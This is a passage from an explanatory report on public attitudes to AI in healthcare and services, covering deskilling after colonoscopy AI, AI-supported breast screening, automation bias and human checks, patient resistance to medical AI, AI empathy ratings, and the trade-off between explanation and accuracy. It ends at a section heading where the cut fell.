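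Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021. The program then switched on or off automatically by date, so the doctors still performed many examinations without it. The researchers compared those examinations with ones from the three months before the program arrived. Detection without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, so inexperience cannot explain the fall.

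The study has two serious weaknesses. First, the doctors became much busier. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, so examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas anyway. Second, detection rates fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

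A change in patients is a less convincing explanation for the fall in detection. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The clinical harm is also uncertain, because the average number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed.

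Osmani also doubts that doctors could lose a skill built over almost three decades in just three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. An endoscopist used to waiting for a box might look less attentively when no box will appear. The harm to a patient whose adenoma is missed would be much the same, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

A Norwegian trial gives some support to this more hopeful view. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 mm across, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

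| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian trial, the only statistically significant change was the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used AI. The other changes are easiest to compare as odds, the chance of finding a growth divided by the chance of finding none. In Poland, the odds without AI fell to 0.69 times their earlier level. For experienced Norwegian doctors, the figure was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible.

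The results are compatible because the researchers tested the doctors at different stages. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. This is only partly reassuring, since few hospitals that adopt a useful program intend to remove it. Their patients are more likely to see a doctor who normally uses AI but must work without it for a day, as in the Polish study.

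The inexperienced Norwegians were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden some deskilling, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Learning could also have hidden deskilling in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that result a reassuring signal. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better in their later colonoscopies, but it covered only six endoscopists. None of this research supports the idea that AI inevitably erodes skill, but the Polish result is a good reason to keep measuring what doctors can do without it.

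### Better results in breast screening

Even if doctors rely on the machine, their patients may be better off. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program first assessed the risk, sent most examinations to one radiologist and the rest to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. This resembles the traffic-light system that the professional in Sheffield imagined, except that a human still looked at every scan.

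Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Over-reliance could have undone this gain if the radiologists had overlooked cancers that the program left unmarked. Some of those cancers would have appeared before the next screening, as interval cancers. The trial's final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), show 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which rules out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit but does not establish a decrease.

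Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The researchers' figure follows from the two rates:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers) = 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

One weakness of this measure is that it rises with any additional cancer found at screening, even one that would never have made the woman ill. Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. But 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups, so false alarms did not increase.

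Detection was also higher with AI in ordinary screening programmes. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced. In a German study of 463,094 women, it was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These comparisons are weaker evidence than MASAI because women were not randomly assigned to screening with or without AI.

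The Polish colonoscopy figures suggest that trials of this kind may overstate the benefits of AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced. Afterward, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. A trial that looked only at the later period would credit AI with an improvement of about 3 points. Budzyń and colleagues argue that deskilling may have inflated the benefits in earlier colonoscopy trials by making doctors perform worse than usual without AI. Their own study does not prove that AI left patients worse off overall, because the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance. But the argument applies to any trial in which the same doctors work in both groups, and comparing their results with those from before the trial would help to test it.

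### Reasoning with a chatbot

A chatbot is harder to check than a program that marks a spot on a scan, because it offers a complete diagnosis in fluent prose. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through six written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

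The doctors with GPT-4 would therefore have scored higher if they had handed in its answers, so they seem to have relied on it too little. The trial's researchers suggest that doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or may not have known how to question the model well, but they did not test either explanation. Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work, such as deciding what to ask a patient. Chatbots have improved greatly since the trial, which makes it more important to find out when doctors should defer to them.

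Doctors can also trust a chatbot too much. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a language model about six cases. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the rest. The training evidently did not fully protect them, but it may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

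These trials measured how well doctors reason on a handful of cases while a chatbot is available. They can't confirm or refute the fear, held by 66% of the public, that people's own problem-solving will weaken over time. A doctor who copies a chatbot's mistake has not necessarily become worse at reasoning, and a person who saves effort on routine questions might put it into harder ones. The fear is plausible, but to test it researchers would have to measure unaided thinking before and after months of regular use, as the Norwegians did with colonoscopy.

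### When does a human check help?

A doctor's review is the safeguard that people ask for most often, but it can make diagnoses less accurate. Suppose that each case has two possible answers and a program gets a share *m* of cases right. A doctor reviews every answer, corrects a share *c* of the mistakes and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct answers. Then:

accuracy with a check = *m*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *m*)*c*

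The check helps only if the doctor corrects more wrong answers than they overturn right ones, so (1 − *m*)*c* must be larger than *mf*. Suppose a doctor corrects half of the program's mistakes (*c* = 0.5) and overturns 3% of its correct answers (*f* = 0.03). If the program is right 90% of the time (*m* = 0.9), the doctor's check raises accuracy to 92.3%. If the program is right 98% of the time, the same check lowers accuracy to 96.1%, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to overturn.

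Automation bias and deskilling weaken the check by reducing *c*, the share of the program's mistakes that the doctor corrects. If that share is only a fifth, even the program with 90% accuracy does slightly worse with the check (89.3%) than without it. A doctor who accepts everything the program proposes leaves its accuracy unchanged but delays the diagnosis. The public demands that the doctor prevail even when the algorithm is more likely to be right. Some patients would therefore miss out on a correct diagnosis, unless the doctor can tell when the algorithm is wrong.

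The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary follow-up appointment. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects breast screening in practice. In the NHS, two people read each mammogram, and when they disagree, further readers decide in a step called arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want to recall the woman for tests. The researchers took old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres, replaced the second reader with a program from Google, and had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs. They already knew which women had cancer or were diagnosed with it over roughly the next three years.

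| Who decides on a recall | Women with cancer recalled | Women without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Human or program, before arbitration | 65.4% | 88.2% |
| Human and program, after arbitration | 49.2% | 96.8% |
| Two humans, after arbitration | 48.0% | 96.5% |

The shares of cancers are low because they include many that nobody found until years later. By these figures, arbitration spared about 3,900 healthy women an unnecessary recall but dismissed about 117 women who had cancer or later developed it, or roughly 33 false alarms avoided for each cancer dismissed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much anxiety and testing one would accept for an earlier diagnosis.

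The program had flagged 93 of the dismissed women, and the original screening had missed the cancer in 80 of them. So the arbitrators discarded much of the early warning that the program could have added. They had some reason to distrust the program, because it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's position. With arbitration, a human and the program together did about as well as two humans. Several of the researchers work for Google, which is a reason to want the study repeated independently.

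Some failures cannot be detected by checking one patient at a time. Sánchez cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been receiving these alerts without realising how poorly the system performed overall. Another program used patients' past medical costs to choose who should get extra care. It missed many Black patients because the health system had spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Hospitals therefore also need someone to examine the results for thousands of patients together.

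A doctor who recognises a mistake must also be willing to overrule the machine. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks doctors may find it safer to agree, because they would have to defend themselves if they wrongly overruled the program. Sánchez notes that a doctor could be legally liable for following a bad recommendation or for rejecting a good one. According to the radiology society RSNA, Dratsch believes that automation bias decreases when doctors feel accountable for their own decisions, and suggests showing them how probable each of the program's answers is. Accountability could make doctors more or less likely to defer to the machine, depending on whether their hospital punishes them more for disagreeing with it or for agreeing without thinking.

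Doctors can protect their skill and independence by reaching a judgement before they see the machine's. The human readers in Warren and colleagues' study did this, because they read the mammograms years before the program did. Working in this order can still save much of the labour. The researchers estimated that, even with 53% more arbitrations, it would cut reading time by about 40%, close to the 44% reduction in reading in MASAI.

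## Why do people object to services without human contact?

In 2016, even participants who had high hopes for machine diagnosis wanted to hear the result from a person, and some disliked the idea of getting scan or blood test results by text message. These objections are part of a fear of depersonalisation, which covers both the lack of human contact and being treated as a member of a category rather than as an individual.

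Lack of human contact and lack of individual treatment are separate faults, and better software could reduce only the second. A benefits officer who reads questions from a script and ignores anything that doesn't fit the form provides human contact but doesn't treat the claimant as an individual. A care robot that has learned how its owner takes her tea and when her knee hurts does treat her as an individual, but she may still spend the whole day without company.

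People's objections depend largely on what the service is for. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's late 2024 survey, 82% feared that people would miss out on human interaction if robots provided care, the highest figure for any concern about any of the eight uses. 68% feared that mental health chatbots would isolate people by replacing human interaction. For loans, the most common concern was that a program would fail to account for individual differences (59%), and about as many people worried about this for welfare claims. A borrower with an irregular income, for example, may want someone to look at the reasons for it.

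In the 2024 survey, 82% selected lost human contact as a drawback of care robots, but only 58% were concerned about the robots overall, so at least 24% selected this drawback without being concerned about the technology itself. Since 55% called the robots beneficial, at least 37% saw a benefit and also selected lost contact as a drawback. Many of them may have been imagining a robot that works alongside human carers. A British survey from 2014, which Ipsos MORI cites, found only 18% in favour of using robots to care for older people and 14% in favour of using them to care for children. But the 2024 survey described robots that carry out physical tasks in hospitals and nursing homes, which sounds less like replacing the carer, so the 55% is weak evidence that people have warmed to the idea.

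### The experiments on neglected uniqueness

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether people resist medical AI because they fear being treated as a type rather than as individuals. They described human and automated providers of the same kind of care, such as skin cancer screening or surgery, and presented their performance in the same format. Participants were less willing to use the automated provider than the human one. They would also pay more to switch from a machine to a human than from a human to a machine.

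Longoni and colleagues attribute this reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", people's concern that a machine will overlook what is unusual about their case. Participants who saw themselves as more unique resisted medical AI more strongly. The researchers report that the reluctance disappeared when they described the machine's care as personalised, when participants were judging care for someone else, or when the machine only supported a human's decision. This last result fits the wish for a doctor to have the final say.

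The most revealing result is that participants were less reluctant about machine care for other people than for themselves. They seem to have thought that standard treatment would do for most people but not for them, since if they had simply thought machines were bad at medicine, they should have been just as reluctant on a stranger's behalf. In Healthcare IT News' *Despite diagnostic advances, patients still wary of AI*, Longoni and Morewedge say people see a machine's care as "suited to treat an average patient". Most patients cannot be unusual in every respect, so some of this worry must be exaggerated.

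A program may miss something that a person would notice. In 2016 a participant in Huddersfield pointed out that a computer might detect slurred speech but not notice that the patient smelled of brandy. Others worried that software listening for signs of depression would not know that it was the anniversary of a death. In *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers*, a patient who had seen the same family doctor for about 40 years said the doctor knew what he could and couldn't take on. A program without that history would be at a disadvantage, as would a doctor meeting him for the first time.

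### How much accuracy makes up for a missing human

Many people will choose a machine if it is clearly better. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed three of the 2019 experiments, in which participants compared a human with a machine on a scale from 1 to 7. A score of 4 meant no preference, and higher scores favoured the machine. The table gives the average scores when the machine had the better record.

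| Type of care | Machine slightly better | Machine much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage (sorting patients by urgency) | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

On average, participants preferred the machine in every case, and Pezzo and Beckstead calculated that none of the six preferences is likely to be due to chance. Participants were still less enthusiastic about a better machine than about a better human.

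Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) reply in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they never claimed people always refuse medical AI. They point to their conjoint experiment, in which participants chose among three providers that differed in type (human or robotic), accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). Whether the provider was human influenced choices the most, followed closely by accuracy, and price mattered much less.

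Participants' preferences also varied widely. On the experiment's scale, a robotic provider lowered the appeal of an option by 29.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 52.2. If preferences followed a bell curve, about 28% of participants preferred the robot, other things being equal. Pezzo and Beckstead accept that uniqueness neglect is important, but warn that other researchers may cite the experiments as if they showed that accuracy cannot compensate for it.

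### What later studies found

Later studies disagree about how strong the preference for a human doctor is, and how much of it comes from the fear of neglect. Frank, Elbæk and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare*, surveyed representative samples in Denmark and France in April and May 2020. When asked who should diagnose them in the pandemic, fewer than one in ten respondents chose AI. But respondents worried almost as much about a human doctor overlooking what was unique about them as about AI doing so. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average worry in Denmark was 0.47 for a doctor and 0.52 for AI, and in France it was 0.69 and 0.70.

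For each standard deviation of additional fear of neglect by AI, people's odds of choosing AI were 0.76 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval (0.56 to 1.03) includes no difference. People who felt that human doctors neglected them were more likely to choose AI, with odds 1.44 times as high (1.07 to 1.96).

This is weaker evidence against the 2019 explanation than it seems. Frank and colleagues held trust in AI constant, but people may distrust AI because they expect it to overlook them. If so, holding trust constant would hide part of the effect of that expectation. A moderate effect would also be hard to detect because only 109 respondents chose AI.

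Americans were much more open to AI in another experiment, reported in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, where 47.1% chose an AI clinic over a human doctor. When the researchers said the clinic would listen carefully to the patient, the odds of choosing it rose by 27%, enough to raise a share of 47% to about 53%. The description also promised attentive staff and a 45-minute interview, so it addressed both complaints at once. The result is consistent with the uniqueness explanation, but it cannot show which complaint mattered.

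People may also use the word "personalised" loosely. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* reports a population experiment that varied the description of medical AI. Respondents expected a less personalised diagnosis when the system decided independently (an effect of 0.35), but frequent mistakes had about twice the effect (0.74). A system could make many mistakes and still tailor its advice to each patient, so some respondents were probably rating the general quality of care. Studies that rely on such ratings may therefore overstate the importance of being treated as an individual.

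The idea seems to apply beyond medicine. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes an analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. On average, people preferred AI only when it seemed more capable than a human and the task did not seem to need personal treatment, as with forecasting a product's sales. They were reluctant to let it diagnose skin cancer or recommend films, even though it can do both well. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, notes that people may see the same task differently. For example, a recruiter might consider sorting CVs impersonal while the applicants consider it very personal.

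However, average resistance to AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a difference of 0.21 standard deviations against AI. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of people judging a human would give a higher rating than the average for AI. They say the resistance varies greatly by context, is changing rapidly, and often results from how researchers study it.

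People may also prefer doctors because they think they know how doctors make decisions. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, by Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, reports experiments with 2,699 people which found that this understanding was partly an illusion. A patient may therefore be confident that a doctor considers individual circumstances while having little idea whether the doctor does.

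### Can a machine connect with someone emotionally?

Participants in the 2016 dialogues thought a machine could never connect with a human emotionally. They may have meant that a machine has no feelings to share, which experiments on its users cannot test. If they meant that people would never feel understood by a machine, evidence now suggests they were wrong, at least about short written messages.

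*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people rated messages, mostly without knowing who had written them. They usually rated AI replies as more empathic than human replies, including those from doctors and professional supporters. Giving the human writers an incentive to do better did not reduce the gap. One analysis of these studies found that AI had an advantage of 0.55 standard deviations, so an average AI reply would score higher than about 71% of human replies.

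*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that people liked AI's empathic replies even though they tended to follow a template. Someone can apparently feel understood by a message much like those many other people receive. The template may do little harm in one short exchange but might become noticeable after months of conversation.

People usually think less of a reply when they learn that it came from AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed participants identical medical advice with different labels. Participants found the advice less empathetic and less reliable, and were less willing to follow it, when the label named AI, even if it said a doctor had supervised the AI. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) argues that such findings are consistent with the high ratings AI replies receive in blind studies, because participants in those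 studies judge the reply, while participants who are told it came from AI judge its source.

The label does not always matter. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants preferred AI's relationship advice whether it was labelled as human or AI. But 31% of them failed a recall check, so many may not have paid attention to the label. Participants also rated the AI's advice higher for overall quality, understanding and motivation to help, but not for emotional empathy, which the 2016 participants said a machine could never have.

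Participants had a similar disagreement about poetry in 2016. Most had mistaken an algorithm's poem for a human's, but some still said it was not art, because a poet writes from experience and a machine has none. A blind test cannot refute this argument, because the argument is about where the poem came from, not how it reads. Other participants got more from the algorithm's poem than from the human one, though one poem of each kind is a poor measure of what machines and poets can do.

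### Feeling understood and having someone's attention

People often respond differently to a sympathetic message depending on whether it is labelled as coming from a person or a machine. This suggests that many people value having a person's attention as well as feeling understood. A friend who gives up an hour to listen shows that the other person matters to them, whereas a chatbot's patience doesn't show this because the chatbot can listen to any number of people at once.

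The label could also lower ratings by making people doubt the quality of the advice, since participants in the experiment by Reis and colleagues found it less reliable as well as less empathetic. But doubts about quality cannot fully explain the objections. DHInsights describes a study in which both medical experts and other people tended to rate AI's answers as more complete and accurate than doctors' answers, yet still wanted a human doctor involved. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) similarly found that people chose to receive empathy from a human despite rating AI's empathy higher.

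*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* provides some evidence that personalised treatment does not make up for the absence of a person. In its experiments, participants' decisions affected how much they and another person earned, and payoffs were lower when an AI sometimes decided in someone's place. Personalising the AI made participants think it matched the other person's decisions more closely (1.94 against 1.54 on a scale from 0 to 4), but the payoffs hardly changed (0.66 against 0.65). Games for money are very different from nursing or therapy, so this is only a hint about how people would react to a personalised care robot.

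The experiments by Shi and colleagues come closer to real emotional support. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a human or an AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the two, told them which, and had them exchange messages for five minutes. Only participants who had chosen AI rated its support as better than a human's. Among those who had chosen a human, AI lost the advantage it usually has in blind studies, even though the human listeners were other participants who were not required to have professional training.

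Human attention also carries the risk of being judged. Before the conversation, participants expected humans to be more supportive than AI but also more judgmental, and they expected the difference in judgment to be larger. They also expected AI to be more confidential. Longoni and colleagues suggest that patients may prefer a machine for stigmatised conditions such as sexually transmitted diseases. Someone who is ashamed may want their problem to be understood precisely without another person knowing about it.

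These preferences can change with use. After the five-minute conversation, people who had talked to AI were more willing to choose it again, including those who had originally wanted a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, conducted with OpenAI, daily conversations about personal matters shifted preferences from humans towards AI, while impersonal conversations did not. This gives some support to the 68% who feared that mental health chatbots would isolate people. But the study measured whom people preferred to talk to, and someone can prefer a chatbot for certain problems without seeing less of their friends. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 33% thought a mental health chatbot could prevent isolation because it would feel human.

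### When human care is hurried or absent

The 2016 facilitators asked participants whether a kind and attentive robot would be better than a human carer who took little interest, and some thought it could be. One participant in Birmingham, who was struggling to cope and had no help, liked the idea of a machine that could detect changes in her voice, mood or skin temperature and alert a nurse. Another, whose mother had a terminal illness, wanted someone physically there because a computer could not show that it cared. Both had good reasons, but the first was comparing the machine with no help at all and the second with a devoted carer.

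Human care can also involve little contact or individual treatment. According to *Unlikely Storyteller*, a typical outpatient visit to a neurologist in China lasts barely three minutes. In the British medication study, some people with dementia and carers also said their appointments felt rushed. They hoped that AI could summarise a patient's history for a doctor who didn't know the patient, and take over other tasks, leaving more time to talk.

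The Danish and French survey supports the idea that people judge a machine partly by the care they already get. People who felt neglected by doctors were more likely to choose AI, as were people with a weaker sense of belonging. Frank and colleagues warn against undermining trust in doctors to encourage the use of AI. Their survey cannot show whether lonely people turn to machines or people drawn to machines become lonelier.

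People with poor access to care do not always welcome robots. People on low incomes can least afford to pay for extra human care, yet only 48% of them thought robotic care assistants would be beneficial, compared with 55% of the public. They may suspect that a robot would replace the care they have instead of adding to it. A robot that lifts and washes someone gives the carer more time to talk if the council keeps the carer's four visits a week, but it leaves the person lonelier if the council cuts the visits to one. A participant in Huddersfield accepted that machines could save money but did not want them used for that if the "human element" disappeared.

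### Being able to reach a person

The public wants access to a human, and part of that is knowing when there isn't one. In one survey, 63% feared it would be unclear to users of mental health chatbots that they were not talking to a person. Telling users is honest, but the experiments with labels suggest that it could make the support less comforting. Hiding the source would be a poor solution, since users might feel deceived if they found out later, and they could not choose a human if they did not know they were talking to a machine.

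People also want to be able to challenge a decision. In the 2024 survey, 65% said that procedures for appealing against AI's decisions would make them more comfortable with the technology, second only to laws and regulation, at 72%. The European Union's data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. But a right of appeal does not guarantee someone to talk to before the decision is made. A claimant who cannot work out which box to tick may give up before there is a decision to appeal against.

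In healthcare, many people seem more willing to use AI when a person is present. In *The algorithm will see you now?*, Wadley reports that American adults were more likely to choose medical AI when a clinician was there. *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?*, a national experiment on family doctor services in China, found that people's willingness to seek care changed little while AI had a small role but fell sharply once it became the main decision-maker.

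People can object to AI even when a human provides the service. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 1,276 adults, participants rated a doctor's empathy at 4.00 on average when the description did not mention AI and 3.80 when it said the doctor used AI for administration. The rating was slightly lower even though administrative AI should give doctors more time for patients. Participants may have taken its use as a sign that the doctor cut corners. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* notes that in other experiments, people were equally accepting of doctors who did and did not use AI.

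For welfare claims, the officer also needs the authority to change the outcome. Speaking to an officer who can only read out the program's decision does not address claimants' fear that their individual circumstances will be ignored. If a claimant missed an appointment because of a funeral, for example, the officer must be able to check this and restore the payment.

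## Will people trade explanation or human control for accuracy?

Some of the most accurate machine learning systems are the hardest to explain. A doctor using a simple program that scores patients' risk from age, weight and blood pressure can see which of the three raised a patient's score. A more complex program may combine hundreds of measurements in ways that even its engineers can't follow.

When the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed people in the UK in late 2024, 62% said an explanation should always accompany a decision, and 8% said accuracy was more important. But when 36 members of the public spent five days considering the same question in 2019, 31 of them chose a very accurate system for diagnosing strokes that gave almost no explanation.

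### What the 62% wanted

The Ada Lovelace Institute told respondents that many AI systems aim to decide faster and more accurately than a human can, but that it may not always be possible to explain a decision, and then offered them several statements. The published 2024 figures are 62% for always giving an explanation, 37% for leaving decisions to humans and 8% for accuracy, which add up to 107%. In the institute's 2022 survey, respondents picked the one statement that best matched their opinion. If they did the same in 2024, the 37% are almost certainly part of the 62%, which leaves about 25% who chose an explanation from the computer.

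| Statement | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is more important than an explanation | 10% | 8% |
| Always explain, even if all AI decisions become less accurate | 22% | about 25% |
| Humans, not computers, should always decide and explain | 31% | 37% |
| Sometimes explain at the cost of accuracy, or don't know | 37% | about 30% |

People who chose the statement about human decisions did not have to give anything up, because it did not mention any loss of accuracy. Only about a quarter of respondents clearly accepted less accurate decisions in return for always getting an explanation. They still outnumbered those who put accuracy first by three to one.

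People under 35 most often chose "sometimes", while those aged 55 and over most often wanted humans to decide. In the same survey, 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, rising to 68% of people on low incomes and 69% of those with few digital skills.

The question left out what the AI was deciding. Someone thinking of a rejected mortgage application has more reason to want an explanation than someone thinking of a film recommendation.

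### Valuing explanation but leaning towards accuracy

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,475 people about particular uses of AI in seven studies. They first asked how important it was that an AI's decisions could be explained in non-technical terms "even if it performs accurately". In representative samples from the United States and Britain, ratings across 20 uses averaged 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. In an earlier American sample, the typical rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that decided by itself and AI that only advised a human.

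The researchers then varied the stakes and the supply of what the AI allocated, such as vaccines or seats for standby passengers. Participants rated explanation as more important when the stakes were high and when there was not enough for everyone. Higher accuracy hardly reduced their interest in explanation, and the average rating stayed above 3.7 even for a system that was right 90% of the time.

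None of these questions required participants to give up accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues tested whether they would, using a slider that ran from AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to AI that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". In the larger of two such studies, 1,344 Americans each judged five uses of AI and, on average, placed the slider 0.32 points towards accuracy.

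The published test statistic of 19.0 shows how large that lean was. It equals the average divided by its standard error, so:

standard deviation = 0.32 × √6,720 / 19.0 ≈ 1.4

The average was only about 0.23 standard deviations from the middle (0.32 / 1.4). This is clear evidence of a mild preference for accuracy, but many participants must have leaned the other way.

High stakes and scarcity made people favour accuracy slightly more, although they had also made explanation seem more important. These results are compatible. When a decision could lead to someone's death, both the reason for it and the risk of a mistake matter more, but people's concern about a mistake may increase more.

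The slider probably favoured accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive. An AI that is "not at all accurate" is also useless, however well someone can explain it, so a participant who was willing to give up five points of accuracy for an explanation could still have put the slider on the accurate side.

Nussberger and colleagues also worry about the consequences of preferring accuracy. Doctors can prescribe a drug without anyone knowing why it works, but a patient who takes it with another drug may have a dangerous reaction. AI systems that nobody understands could also interact dangerously, for example when one diagnoses patients and another decides who gets a scarce treatment. Officials can also use complexity as an excuse. When a distribution plan for Covid-19 vaccines put administrators ahead of frontline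 health workers, those responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple set of rules that people had written by hand.

### What the 2019 juries decided

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on the two citizens' juries, which met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019 with 18 people in each. From 451 applicants, the organisers chose 36 jurors to resemble the population of England in age, sex, ethnicity, education and attitude to automation. At the start, 23 of the 36 were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improved, the same share as in a national survey.

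For two days the jurors heard from expert witnesses, including one who argued for accuracy and one who argued for explanation. They then discussed four uses of AI and voted anonymously on which of three systems an organisation should choose for each. Someone could trace the 75% accurate system's reasoning from start to finish, the 85% accurate system showed which facts mattered but not how, and the 95% accurate system offered almost no explanation.

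| Decision | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offering offenders rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Choosing the fully explained system over the most accurate one meant accepting 20 more wrong decisions in every 100. Hardly any jurors would make that choice in healthcare, but 15 of the 36 would in criminal justice, even though the organisers had described the fully explained system as less accurate than a human expert.

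In the stroke case, jurors wanted a fast and correct diagnosis and thought an explanation could wait. They noted that patients don't usually ask how a doctor identified their stroke. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Some pointed out that a patient could not change the medical facts behind a match.

A rejected job applicant, by contrast, could use the reasons to improve the next application or to challenge an unfair decision. Jurors also cared less about accuracy in recruitment because they doubted there was a single best person for a job. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation would help an offender change and let officers discuss the decision. They were more worried about bias in both areas than in healthcare because they considered the data more subjective. Some, however, saw AI as a way to correct the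 biases of recruiters and police officers.

*Project explAIn* (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, 2019) reports that no juror wanted explanations in every setting, and that most thought them less important where a human would not normally give one. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, helped commission the juries. The project also held discussions with people who develop, buy or oversee AI systems, and they disagreed about whether to hold AI to the same standard as humans. Some thought it unreasonable to expect more of a machine than of a person. Others replied that people often give explanations that make themselves look good, so copying human practice would set the standard too low.

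The contrast between healthcare and the other cases may be partly due to the witnesses. In the health cases, jurors heard from people close to the patients' side, including someone waiting for a kidney. In the other cases, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts who would use the systems. Hearing from a rejected applicant might have made explanation seem even more important. On recruitment, the Manchester jury split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one. The health results are more convincing because both juries agreed on them.

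The organisers picked the accuracy figures to make the trade-off clear, not to describe real systems. Some experts think the trade-off is false. Van der Veer and colleagues note that a simple model can sometimes be as accurate as a complex one, in which case nobody has to give up accuracy for an explanation.

### How a conjoint experiment measures a trade-off

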